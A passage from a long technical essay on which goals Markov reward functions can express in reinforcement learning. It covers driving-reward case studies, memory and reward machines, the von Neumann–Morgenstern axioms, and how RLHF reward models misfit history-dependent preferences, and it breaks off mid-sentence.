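These numbers are very weak evidence about what people want from robots. Specifying one ordering of 81 policies takes about 400 bits, and a typical ordering has no shorter description. It might rank one policy first, a nearly identical policy seventieth, and a very different one second. Nobody has goals like that; people describe what they want in a sentence or two, and a short description usually refers to some feature of the world that a reward can also depend on.

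Suppose Alice wants the robot on the eight-cell ring to start in cell 0 and keep out of cell 4. Of the 256 policies, 224 do this. A reward of −1 for entering cell 4 gives all 224 a value of 0 and every other policy a negative value, so the task is exactly expressible. There are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 224 policies out of 256, but the ring allows only 16 different behaviours from cell 0, so rewards can express at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets in total. A random set of 224 policies would therefore almost certainly be inexpressible, even though Alice's very simple task is expressible.

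Reaching a place is just as easy to express. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving and the run then ends, every policy that arrives has a higher value than every policy that never does.

The sampling experiment and the count show that inexpressible tasks are abundant among the tasks one could write down. These results would apply to real goals only if people chose goals without regard to structure. Abel and colleagues' finding about dissimilar policies is more useful because it identifies a feature to look for. A person who would accept either of two very different ways of doing something, but no mixture of them, probably has an inexpressible goal. Circling a pillar in either direction is one example, and agreeing on which side of the road to drive on might be another.

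Skalse and Abate make a similar-sounding claim about more natural goals. They write that Markov rewards can express "almost no" tasks in three families: those with several objectives, those that involve risk, and those about what remains possible. This claim summarises theorems, such as the one showing that a reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, so it doesn't tell us how often inexpressible goals occur either. Weighted sums are a tiny part of all possible rules for combining objectives, but they may be a large part of the rules people use.

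The claim also depends on treating a task as a complete ordering of policies. If a task is instead a single deterministic policy, a reward can always express it. For the same list of goals, rewards can therefore express almost none under the first definition and all under the second.

### What designers of driving rewards ask for

Autonomous driving is a good source of real goals because researchers have written many reward functions for it and others have examined them closely. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and set out the full reward functions from ten of them, often after writing to the researchers for missing details. A typical one, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side.

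Only one of the ten rewards has a term, a penalty for running out of time, that clearly depends on more than the latest step. At least four contain a threshold, such as a penalty for being more than two metres from the planned route, but each threshold applies to a position or speed at a single moment, which a Markov reward can easily express. None of the ten limits an accumulated total, such as the expected number of collisions per trip, or accounts for how much the total reward varies from trip to trip.

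These rewards don't show that nearly all driving goals are expressible, because researchers had written them for standard algorithms and so had already left out anything that didn't fit. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by trial and error. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) describes the weighted sum as a way to simplify the problem and adds that human drivers change their objectives with the circumstances.

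The goals researchers had before they wrote a formula are more informative. Knox and colleagues list attributes that a driving reward might need, including progress, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use and passengers' experience, and then try to define some of them. Progress is awkward to define. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second service. Rewards can express this preference because the car's position is part of the state, so Alice can base the reward on where the trip ends instead of on the distance covered.

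They also suggest that success might mean reaching the destination *and* not colliding, which a sum of separate reward terms can misrepresent. Whether a Markov reward can express that depends on what happens after a crash. In eight of the ten papers, a collision ends the run, so any car that arrives has avoided one. If the car could drive on after a crash and the state didn't record the damage, the reward for arriving would need to depend on the past.

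Passengers' experience is a better candidate for an inexpressible goal. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate the trip at the end, and that rating can depend on the whole ride. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers three papers that penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This penalty is a Markov reward only if the state includes the car's current acceleration. Another reward function in the review gives a bonus for completing 40% and 60% of the route, so the state needs enough information to tell when the car first reaches each mark.

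Priorities may be the most common source of inexpressible goals. Abouelazm and colleagues describe driving as a set of conflicting objectives with different priorities, yet most of the rewards they reviewed just add the terms together. They found one paper that ranks its objectives strictly, with correct lane changes first, then safety, traffic rules and comfort, and a threshold for each. They recommend rulebooks, which are lists of rules ordered by priority, as a better starting point. If driving experts want a strict ranking, most published driving rewards replace an inexpressible goal with a weighted sum. Suitable weights might still make the intended policy optimal, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that designers have little guidance on how to choose them.

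To assess how driving rewards treat risk, Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average before each reward favoured driving over staying parked. Under seven of the nine rewards they could test, driving halfway and crashing scored higher than not leaving. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk teenager. These rewards are badly wrong about risk because the penalty for a collision is too small. Alice could correct that with a larger penalty, so the error isn't evidence that her goal is inexpressible.

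### Studies of designers and recent frameworks

Experiments with reward designers provide limited evidence about the designers' own goals, because the experimenters usually supply the goal. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between reward functions to match somebody else's preferences. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred, but the researchers judged the results by seven criteria of their own, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping.

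In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues give the example of a true performance measure that is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A Markov reward can express this measure whenever success is visible in the state. The experts in their study still wrote bad rewards, because they judged how good each action was on its own and forgot that the agent would add the rewards up. This shows that people often mistranslate goals that a reward could have expressed, so it is risky to infer from a bad reward that the goal was inexpressible.

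Two recent frameworks start from a description of the task, so they come closer to recording what somebody wants. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) reduces six everyday aims for a car trip, such as avoiding tolls and driving smoothly, to four basic ones: less time, lower cost, fewer collisions and less discomfort. It then suggests a measure for each. Trip time and cost accumulate step by step, while the other two measures, peak acceleration or jerk and passenger satisfaction, describe the whole trip.

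The goal of minimising a trip's peak jolt is easy to state, but it can't be written as a sum of penalties for each jolt. Suppose one trip has three jolts of size 3 and another has a single jolt of size 5. The first trip has the lower peak but the higher total, so penalising the total ranks them wrongly. Penalising the cube of each jolt ranks them correctly, at 81 against 125, but two more jolts of size 3 would raise the first trip's penalty to 135 and make the ranking wrong again. Shi and Knox use a weighted sum, but they weight measurements of the whole trip, so their reward need not be Markov.

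In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use language models to propose what a reward should measure, then learn the weights from preferences. They test the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two goals for each. One of the six goals is to keep lockdown rules from fluctuating, which depends on past rules, though perhaps only the previous day's. Two mention a health risk or a risk of death, and one is to keep safe distances between vehicles.

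A rough count of all these goals and reward functions gives:

| Source | Number counted | Involve earlier steps | Involve a threshold | Mention risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues: driving rewards | 10 | 1 | at least 4 | 0 |
| Shi and Knox: measures for a car trip | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues: goals in three simulators | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Four of the 20 goals involve history, and even those may be expressible if the state contains the right information. The thresholds concern single moments, and a reward can average a risk of death like any other penalty. However, the sample is tiny, most of it is about driving, and deciding what counts as history takes some judgement. Also, the six simulator goals summarize reward functions that already existed, so they were expressible from the start.

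*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) doesn't start from rewards. It catalogues requirements that recur in robot missions and writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) uses 22 such patterns. One is avoiding a place altogether, which a simple penalty can express. Others depend on the past, such as avoiding a place until something else has happened, or visiting a place at least, exactly or at most twice.

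These patterns show that engineers have a use for goals that involve history, but not how often they need them, because a catalogue lists each pattern once however many people need it. The ten missions that the 2019 paper uses to check its patterns don't show this either, since the researchers made them by combining patterns at random.

### What a census would need

No one appears to have surveyed real goals to see how many are inexpressible. A useful survey would ask people who are about to deploy a system what they want it to do, before anyone has written a reward. It would need to cover several industries and sample projects rather than published papers, since designers who couldn't express their goal as a reward may never publish the work.

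The researchers would then show each person pairs of possible behaviours, including bad ones, and ask which is better or whether they are equally good. They would also record the state the engineers planned to give the agent, because a goal can be expressible with one state and inexpressible with another. In a small model of the environment, Abel and colleagues' linear program could then check whether any Markov reward fits the answers. If none does, more answers can't make one fit. If one does, further answers might still rule it out, so the census would tend to undercount inexpressible goals.

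People also make mistakes. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can fit their answers, even one with memory. Repeating some of the questions would help distinguish such mistakes from settled preferences that a Markov reward can't represent.

A yes-or-no result would still treat a harmless tie and a disastrous reversal alike, so the census should also report whether some reward at least leads to an acceptable best policy, and how closely the best available reward matches the person's ranking. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested on practitioners, could measure that match by comparing two rankings of the same trajectories. The sample wouldn't have to be very large. With 200 randomly chosen goals, as many as Abel and colleagues drew for each data point, an inexpressible share of around 10% would have a margin of error of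 about four percentage points.

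## Whether history or extra state features close the gap

A goal can be inexpressible under one definition of the state and expressible under another, so the obvious fix is to change the definition. In the ring example, adding one entry to the state is enough.

### Adding a direction to the ring

Suppose the robot's state records its last direction as well as its cell. Alice pays 1 whenever the robot steps the same way as last time, and 0 otherwise. The first step earns nothing because there is no earlier step to match. With γ = 0.9, circling in either direction is worth

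0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

A robot that shuttles between two cells reverses at every step, so it earns 0. The best of the 254 bad policies earns 4.22 by going almost all the way round before it turns back. This reward therefore passes the strict test that every reward defined on the cell number failed.

The repair works because "cell 3 after a clockwise step" and "cell 3 after a counterclockwise step" are now different states, and Alice can make a different action best in each. The two good policies also now differ only in the first step, because after that both keep moving in the direction of the last step.

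The new reward also works with the one-way gate between cells 3 and 4, as long as Alice rewards only completed steps. Counterclockwise circling is still worth 9, more than any other behavior, so Bob does the task in the only direction still possible, whereas the simple clockwise reward led him to shuttle.

The two-state task from Abel and colleagues has a similar repair. If the state records Bob's last action and Alice gives a reward of 1 for each change of action, policies 12 and 21 are worth 9, and 11 and 22 are worth 0. Bowling and colleagues credit a general version of this repair to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which attaches a "reward bundle" to the environment. The bundle is a finite-state machine that defines an otherwise non-Markov reward.

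Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, explain why adding memory to the state works. The construction pairs each world state s with a memory state q. The world still changes with probabilities that depend only on s and the action, and the memory then updates by a fixed rule. The next pair therefore depends only on the current pair and the action, so the pair is a Markov state and a reward that depends on it is a Markov reward. Reward machines are one way to supply the memory. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it, which requires just one bit of memory to record whether a request is outstanding.

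Memory also gives Bob new policies, which Alice has to judge. The enlarged ring has 17 states and 2¹⁷ = 131,072 deterministic policies, one of which turns round after every full lap and is worth 8.24. Suppose Alice would accept a robot that always turns after a lap or one that never does, but not one that turns once and then stops turning. No reward on the enlarged state makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal, because whether the robot may turn now depends on whether it turned a lap ago. Another bit of memory would make this task expressible, but other tasks would remain inexpressible, because every finite environment with a choice in at least two states has inexpressible tasks, even if it already includes memory.

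### What perfect memory can express

To see which goals memory can repair, suppose that the state records the whole history. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over probability distributions of histories. Write A ≿ B if Alice finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B if she is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice has four axioms:

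1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some p from 0 to 1 gives pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

By their theorem, Alice's preference satisfies all four conditions exactly when we can assign each history h a utility u(h) such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The utility is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

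Bowling and colleagues turn this utility into a reward for each new step t after a history h:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When Bob adds up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole run minus the utility of the empty history. Maximising expected total reward is then the same as maximising Alice's expected utility.

The earlier gamble shows how this works. Bob receives 0 or 4 at random, then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing, and Alice scores him by the square root of his total. The reward for the second step is the amount by which it raises that square root:

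| First payment | Reward for the certain 1 | Average reward for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Bob now plays safe after 0 and gambles after 4, as Alice wants, and the reward ranks all his other policies as she does. This only requires the state to include his total so far.

With perfect memory, every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a reward. Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds trivially in this sense. They add that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute the reward, because it generally depends on the complete history.

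### The axiom that removes the need for memory

A fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, describes the goals that need no memory. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different futures, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for some number γ(t) from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it, and the shrinkage must be the same for every pair of futures.

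The axiom itself mentions only preferences. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side of the equation into a lottery:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t then A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t then B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

If γ(t) = 1, for example, Alice faces an even chance of A or B and doesn't mind which one comes after t.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility has the form

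u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with u(empty history) = 0

The proof begins with the first four axioms, which guarantee a utility function u. Alice can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the single step t. Substituting h for A and the empty history for B in the fifth axiom gives u(t then h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t then h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, which is the fifth axiom.

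The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom. Alice prefers action 2 to action 1 in the right state after action 1 in the left state, but prefers action 1 after action 2 in the left state. Under the axiom, each preference would be the same difference in utility multiplied by a nonnegative number, so the two couldn't be opposite. The task of circling the ring breaks the axiom in the same way, because which next step is better depends on the previous step.

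The theorem extends the earlier result of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Their assumption that Alice can ignore the past when she compares futures is equivalent to the fifth axiom if γ(t) can be any positive number. A stronger assumption, additivity, corresponds to γ(t) = 1 at every step. When preferences depend on the past, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding past information to the state.

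The theorem covers some preferences that fail the test for an expressible task, because it lets γ vary from step to step. In the earlier example, Bob's first step either preserved the worth of what followed or halved it. That preference satisfies all five axioms, with γ equal to 1 for one choice of first step and 0.5 for the other, but no Markov reward with a fixed discount represents it. When the designer and the agent are separate, Bowling and colleagues let the designer send rewards that already include the discounts from earlier steps, so the amount she sends depends on the past. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed discount would need a state that records whether the first step halved the worth of what followed.

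With memory in the state, a reward can also express a sum of objectives that have different discounts. In Pitis's example of work and play, suppose the state counts the steps from 0 and Bob's discount is 0.9. Alice gives a reward of 0.3 for work at every step and 0.5 × (0.5/0.9)ⁿ for play at step n. The reward for play is higher than the reward for work at the first step (0.5 versus 0.3) but lower at the next (0.28 versus 0.3). Bob therefore plays once and then works forever, which is the best plan under the summed objectives.

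If all five axioms hold, Alice doesn't need to rank whole policies to find the reward. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that considers only single steps, the same steps taken twice in a row, and the empty history. It sorts these and, for each one, finds the probability that makes Alice indifferent between it and a lottery over the best and the worst. These probabilities give the utilities, and comparing a step with the same step taken twice gives its discount. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. The algorithm assumes the axioms hold, so Alice has to know that her preferences satisfy them.

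### Goals that break the first four axioms

A reward with perfect memory still averages over runs. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) u(h)

where the sum runs over complete histories. This is the same kind of formula as the one for occupancy, with whole histories in place of state-action pairs. Any ranking that comes from it satisfies the first four axioms, so memory can't repair a ranking that breaks one of them.

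Constraints on averages break two. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, Bob chooses L or R twice, which gives four histories. Alice wants the highest expected main reward that keeps the expected second reward at 0 or above, and she prefers anything that meets this condition to anything that doesn't. These payoffs produce the failures they describe:

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
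|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A lottery with even chances of RL and RR has an expected main reward of 1 and an expected second reward of 0, so it meets the constraint. LL breaks the constraint, so Alice prefers the lottery. Her preference reverses when each option is mixed evenly with RR. The lottery becomes a one-quarter chance of RL and otherwise RR, with a main reward of 0.5. LL becomes an even chance of LL or RR, with a main reward of 2 and a second reward of exactly 0. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so Alice prefers the one with LL for its higher main reward, which violates independence.

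No set of utilities fits both preferences. The first requires

u(LL) < ½ u(RL) + ½ u(RR)

and the second requires

½ u(LL) + ½ u(RR) > ¼ u(RL) + ¾ u(RR)

Subtracting ½ u(RR) from both sides of the second inequality and doubling gives u(LL) > ½ u(RL) + ½ u(RR), which contradicts the first. Each history already has its own utility here, so giving Bob more memory would not resolve the contradiction.

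Continuity fails too. Let A be the even chance of RL or RR, let B be an even chance of LR or RR, and let C be LL. A and B both meet the constraint and A has the higher main reward, so Alice ranks A above B and B above C. But any chance of C, however small, makes a mixture of A and C break the constraint. She therefore ranks every such mixture below B, while A alone ranks above B, and there is no point of indifference in between. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here and call it infeasible, although the first half of their example needs it to be feasible. Using LL avoids the problem.)

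Memory doesn't let a reward single out the best policy either. Alice's favourite plan is to choose LL or RR with equal probability. As with the concert ticket, any reward that makes this lottery optimal also makes always choosing LL optimal.

A run of LL is acceptable only because Bob was likely enough to produce RR instead, and the run's history doesn't contain that fact. Bowling and colleagues discuss sequential consistency, the principle that the right behaviour after some history shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. Szepesvári's example violates this principle. Before the start, the best plan has Bob move with probability 0.25 if he begins on the left. But if the constraint is evaluated once he knows he is on the left, moving with any positive probability breaks it.

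If Alice instead applies her limit to each run, memory does help. A regulator might take a taxi off the road after its second accident in a year. If the state includes the number of accidents so far that year, a reward can penalise driving after the second one. This rule differs from a limit on the average accident rate, and the regulator may not want it, but an engineer should ask which she means.

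The same distinction applies to balancing water between two plants. If Alice wants the smaller of the plants' *expected* totals to be as large as possible, her preference violates independence, so no reward can express it, however much memory the state includes. If she instead scores each run by how much water the drier plant received, her score depends only on the history, and adding running totals to the state makes it expressible. Similarly, a reward can't favour a fair draw for the concert ticket if the draw is only a probability inside Bob's policy. If Bob has to toss a real coin and the state records the result, Alice can reward him for giving the ticket to the winner.

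Strict priorities violate continuity, and values that Alice can't compare violate completeness, so adding memory fixes neither problem. But these limits concern preferences over lotteries, and chance may play a smaller part in a particular task. On the ring, the 256 deterministic policies produce 16 behaviours from cell 0, and the first eight steps distinguish them. A reward with an eight-step memory can rank those 16 behaviours in any order.

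### Repairing the best policy without the ordering

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of variance penalties to the fifth axiom and write that a larger state can overcome it. This is true of the best policy. Suppose Bob first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, Alice wants him to choose the opposite of what he received. She can reward him for doing so if the state records the first reward.

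Her ranking of the other policies is a different matter. Set the penalty at four times the variance. Suppose that Bob always chooses 1 after receiving 0, and that after receiving 1 he chooses another 1 with probability q. His total is 2 with probability q/2 and otherwise 1, so Alice's score is

1 + q/2 − 4 × (q/2)(1 − q/2) = 1 − 1.5q + q²

| Chance q of a second 1 | Alice's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
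| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

As q goes from 0 to 1, the score falls and then rises again. Under a reward function, however much memory it has, value is an average over histories, so it changes linearly with q. A reward that ranks q = 0 first must therefore rank q = 0.75 above q = 1, but Alice ranks q = 1 above q = 0.75. The penalty therefore violates independence as well as the fifth axiom, and adding memory fixes only the violation of the fifth axiom.

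As on the ring, the mismatch matters if training stops early. If Bob starts at q = 1 and stops at 0.75, the reward has gone up but Alice's score has gone down. The square-root score doesn't have this problem, because it satisfies all four of the original axioms and the running total repairs its whole ranking.

### Facts that nobody records

Memory can only store what somebody observes. Alice, the designer, may observe more than Bob does, and Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by defining the preference over her observations. A reward can then depend on facts missing from Bob's state.

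On the ring, this would be enough in principle. Alice could track the last direction herself and reward Bob for keeping it, while he saw only the cell number. The two circling policies need no memory, so they would still be worth 9, while every other deterministic policy based on the cell would be worth at most 4.22. But the same step from the same cell would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and Bob could not see why. Trapasso and colleagues note that hiding the memory makes the problem partially observable, which their guarantees do not cover.

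In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025), an agent on a grid had to visit lettered squares in a set order while a monitor tracked its progress and issued rewards. Over 1,000 episodes, agents that could see the monitor's state learned the task, but an agent that received rewards without seeing that state didn't learn it reliably. Moving onto the square marked C was right if the agent had already visited A and B and ended in failure otherwise, and without the monitor's state the agent couldn't tell whether it had visited them.

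Some facts are hidden from Alice as well. Suppose that the floor in cell 4 is wet in some runs, that a robot crossing it then leaves tracks, and that there is no moisture sensor. Two runs with identical records can have different results, but they must receive the same reward. If Alice knows that the floor is wet half the time, she can penalize Bob's first crossing by half of what the tracks would warrant. This ranks his policies correctly on average, because he can't respond to the moisture either. If the floor is actually wet nine times in ten, this penalty is too low, and she needs a sensor to find out because the records don't include moisture.

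Goals about what remains possible can also need an extra state feature instead of a longer history. Even a complete record of Bob working in the cellar doesn't show whether he could have left, but a feature recording whether the cellar has stairs does.

### What the extra state costs

Adding the last direction to the state only doubles the number of states, from the ring's eight cells to 16, not counting the start. Adding the complete history creates many more, because after 20 steps the robot could have followed any of 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of directions.

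Most of that detail is usually irrelevant. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest memory that a given preference needs over a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, if the decision maker values each possible continuation the same after either one, and if they remain equivalent after any shared next step. When Alice rewards keeping direction and counts only future rewards, all histories that end in the same cell with the same last direction share one memory state. Haskell proves that, under certain assumptions about the preference, no smaller memory supports the same step-by-step evaluation. The preferences needn't follow expected utility, so this memory can support dynamic programming for some goals that no reward represents.

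For attitudes to risk, the usual memory is the total reward so far. If each step pays 0 or 1 without discounting, there are 21 possible totals after 20 steps. With a discount of 0.9, every sequence of payments gives a different total, so there are again about a million possible totals. An engineer can round the totals, but then the reward only approximates Alice's goal.

Extra states also take longer to learn. Trapasso and colleagues point out that an algorithm which treats each pair of world state and memory state as a separate situation has to relearn how the world works for every memory state. The number of samples it needs then grows with

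world states × memory states × actions

Their own algorithm learns the world and the memory separately, so its requirement grows with

(world states × actions) + (world states × memory states)

each weighted by the number of samples that part needs. Take 225 cells, four actions and ten memory states, with 39 samples for each part of the world and one for each part of the memory, the settings in their experiments. The first method needs 351,000 samples and the second 37,350.

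In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, an agent had to collect a letter, go back for a coffee and deliver both to an office. The standard method took 49,759 steps on average to find a policy as good as the optimal one, and the separated method took 14,483. When the algorithm was also given the memory's rules in advance, it took 4,150. Much of the extra training that memory requires therefore seems avoidable, at least when the memory is small and the agent can see it.

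Some tasks need unbounded memory. Donnelly and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for seeing A some number of times and then B exactly as many times. A machine with k memory states can't do this for every number, because at least two of the counts from 0 to k must leave it in the same state, and it would then reward the same number of Bs for both. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, which let a machine represent any reward function that a formal language can describe, but the set of memory states may then be infinite. Donnelly and colleagues warn that standard table-based learning isn't guaranteed to converge in that case, and they kept the memory finite in their own experiments.

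In practice this limit seems mild. If a warehouse holds 50 pallets, a robot that must return as many as it took only has to count to 50. Discounting also reduces the memory needed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 100 steps add at most 0.0003 to the return, so remembering the first 100 steps is enough to compute the value of every policy almost exactly.

Somebody also has to decide what the memory should contain. A machine that tracks coffee requests needs a signal that means "request", and an engineer usually defines it. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, remove part of this work by learning the machine from data, without a predefined list of high-level events. But their method starts from an existing non-Markov reward and finds an equivalent Markov one. Alice still has to produce rewards that reflect her goal, and if she has overlooked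 that direction matters, the data won't show it.

### Other ways to state an objective

Memory is one of several ways to go beyond a Markov reward. The comparison of 17 formalisms by Subramani and colleagues counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, so a reward machine in their comparison gives memory to the reward but not to the agent. They prove that each of five formalisms can express a task that the other four can't:

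| Formalism | How it scores a policy | An example it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with a finite memory attached to the reward | Circling the ring in either direction |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Some function of the expected return | Keeping the discounted count of an action as close as possible to 5 |
| Regularised reward | Expected return plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices | Drawing lots evenly for the concert ticket |
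| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run satisfies a logical formula | Never entering one room before visiting another |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Maximising the long-run share of time in one cell, however long it takes to get there |

A regularised reward can express the ticket task because Alice can assign the same reward for choosing either friend and add a bonus for randomness, which is largest for an even draw. An outer nonlinear reward can express the count task because it applies its function after averaging over runs. A reward with memory, by contrast, can only score each run and then average the scores.

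One of the 17 formalisms can express everything the others can, because it lets Alice rank all policies directly, in any order. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general. Even optimising an arbitrary score for each trajectory, which perfect memory allows, is generally intractable. Since none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise, they advise practitioners to learn several and choose one to suit the task. For the ring, that could be a reward with one remembered direction. For the concert ticket, it could be a bonus for randomness.

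## Rewards learned from human feedback and language models

A remembered direction or a bonus for randomness helps only if Alice knows that her task needs one. If she prefers not to write a reward herself, she can show people examples of Bob's behaviour and fit a reward to their judgements, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This avoids many of the mistakes people make when they write reward formulas by hand. But if the fitted reward is Markov, it still can't express an inexpressible task.

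### Where the assumption enters

In the usual version, people watch two short clips and choose the one they prefer. A program then looks for the reward r that makes their choices most likely under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of r over A − sum of r over B))

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the sum of r over a clip its partial return. They point out that nearly all recent work assumed that people's choices depend only on this sum. The Markov assumption is in r itself, typically a neural network that takes one transition and outputs a number. As Subramani and colleagues note, this design presupposes that a Markov reward can express the task. The design is still used. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects people's reasons as well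 as their choices, but its model also scores each step separately and then combines the scores.

The two-state task shows what happens when the assumption is false. Suppose each clip lasts two steps and starts on the left, and people prefer 12 or 21 to 11 or 22 in 90% of comparisons. Let a be the extra reward for action 2 over action 1 on the left, and b the extra reward on the right. The clips 11, 12, 21 and 22 have total rewards of 0, b, a and a + b, apart from a constant.

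To match people's choices between 12 and 11, b would have to be log 9, or about 2.2, but to match their choices between 21 and 22, it would have to be −2.2. If all four pairings of a good clip with a bad one are equally common, the best fit is b = 0, and a = 0 for the same reason. The fitted reward therefore predicts an even split on comparisons that people decide nine to one, and collecting more data would only make the estimates of a and b more precise.

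With an uneven mix of clips, the program converges on a different proxy. If 12 is the good clip in three-quarters of the comparisons and 21 in the rest, the best fit is b = 0.85 and a = −0.85:

| Clip | Fitted sum | People prefer it to a bad clip | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85 | 90% | 70% |
| 21 | −0.85 | 90% | 30% |
| 11 or 22 | 0 | – | – |

People like clips 12 and 21 equally, but the learned reward ranks 21 below both bad clips because 21 appeared less often. With enough data, the program finds the reward that best predicts people's choices among the clips they saw, so the clips Alice selects partly determine which proxy she gets.

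An engineer could easily mistake this misfit for careless answers. Showing the same pair to many people would help tell the two apart, because careless answers wouldn't agree 90% of the time.

### What people's judgements depend on

Early evidence that people don't rate each step in isolation came from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Each worker learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two runs. In the third run, every dog took the same safe but slow route. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and gave the first step of the third run these ratings:

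| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The "bad" group differed significantly from the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The same step from the same cell therefore tended to earn praise after bad behaviour and blame after better behaviour, which a Markov reward can't represent because it gives each step a single value.

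Yet a Markov reward can easily express the workers' task, which was to reach a goal quickly and avoid certain cells. MacGlashan and colleagues explain the ratings as comments on improvement, modelled by the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the learner's current behaviour from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value if it takes action a first. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 1 and 2. The middle action gets +1 if the learner usually takes the worst one and −1 if it usually takes the best. So the experiment is good evidence that ratings aren't rewards, but it doesn't show that the goal behind them is inexpressible.

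Treating ratings as rewards can still cause errors. MacGlashan and colleagues tested TAMER, an algorithm that treats each rating as an example of a fixed reward. They gave a robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, but it then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying. Their algorithm, COACH, avoids this problem by treating ratings as advantages. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the ratings are advantages, and proposed a variant that they proved converges.

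Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, instead gave the reward model a memory. In place of a sum of R(s, a), they fit

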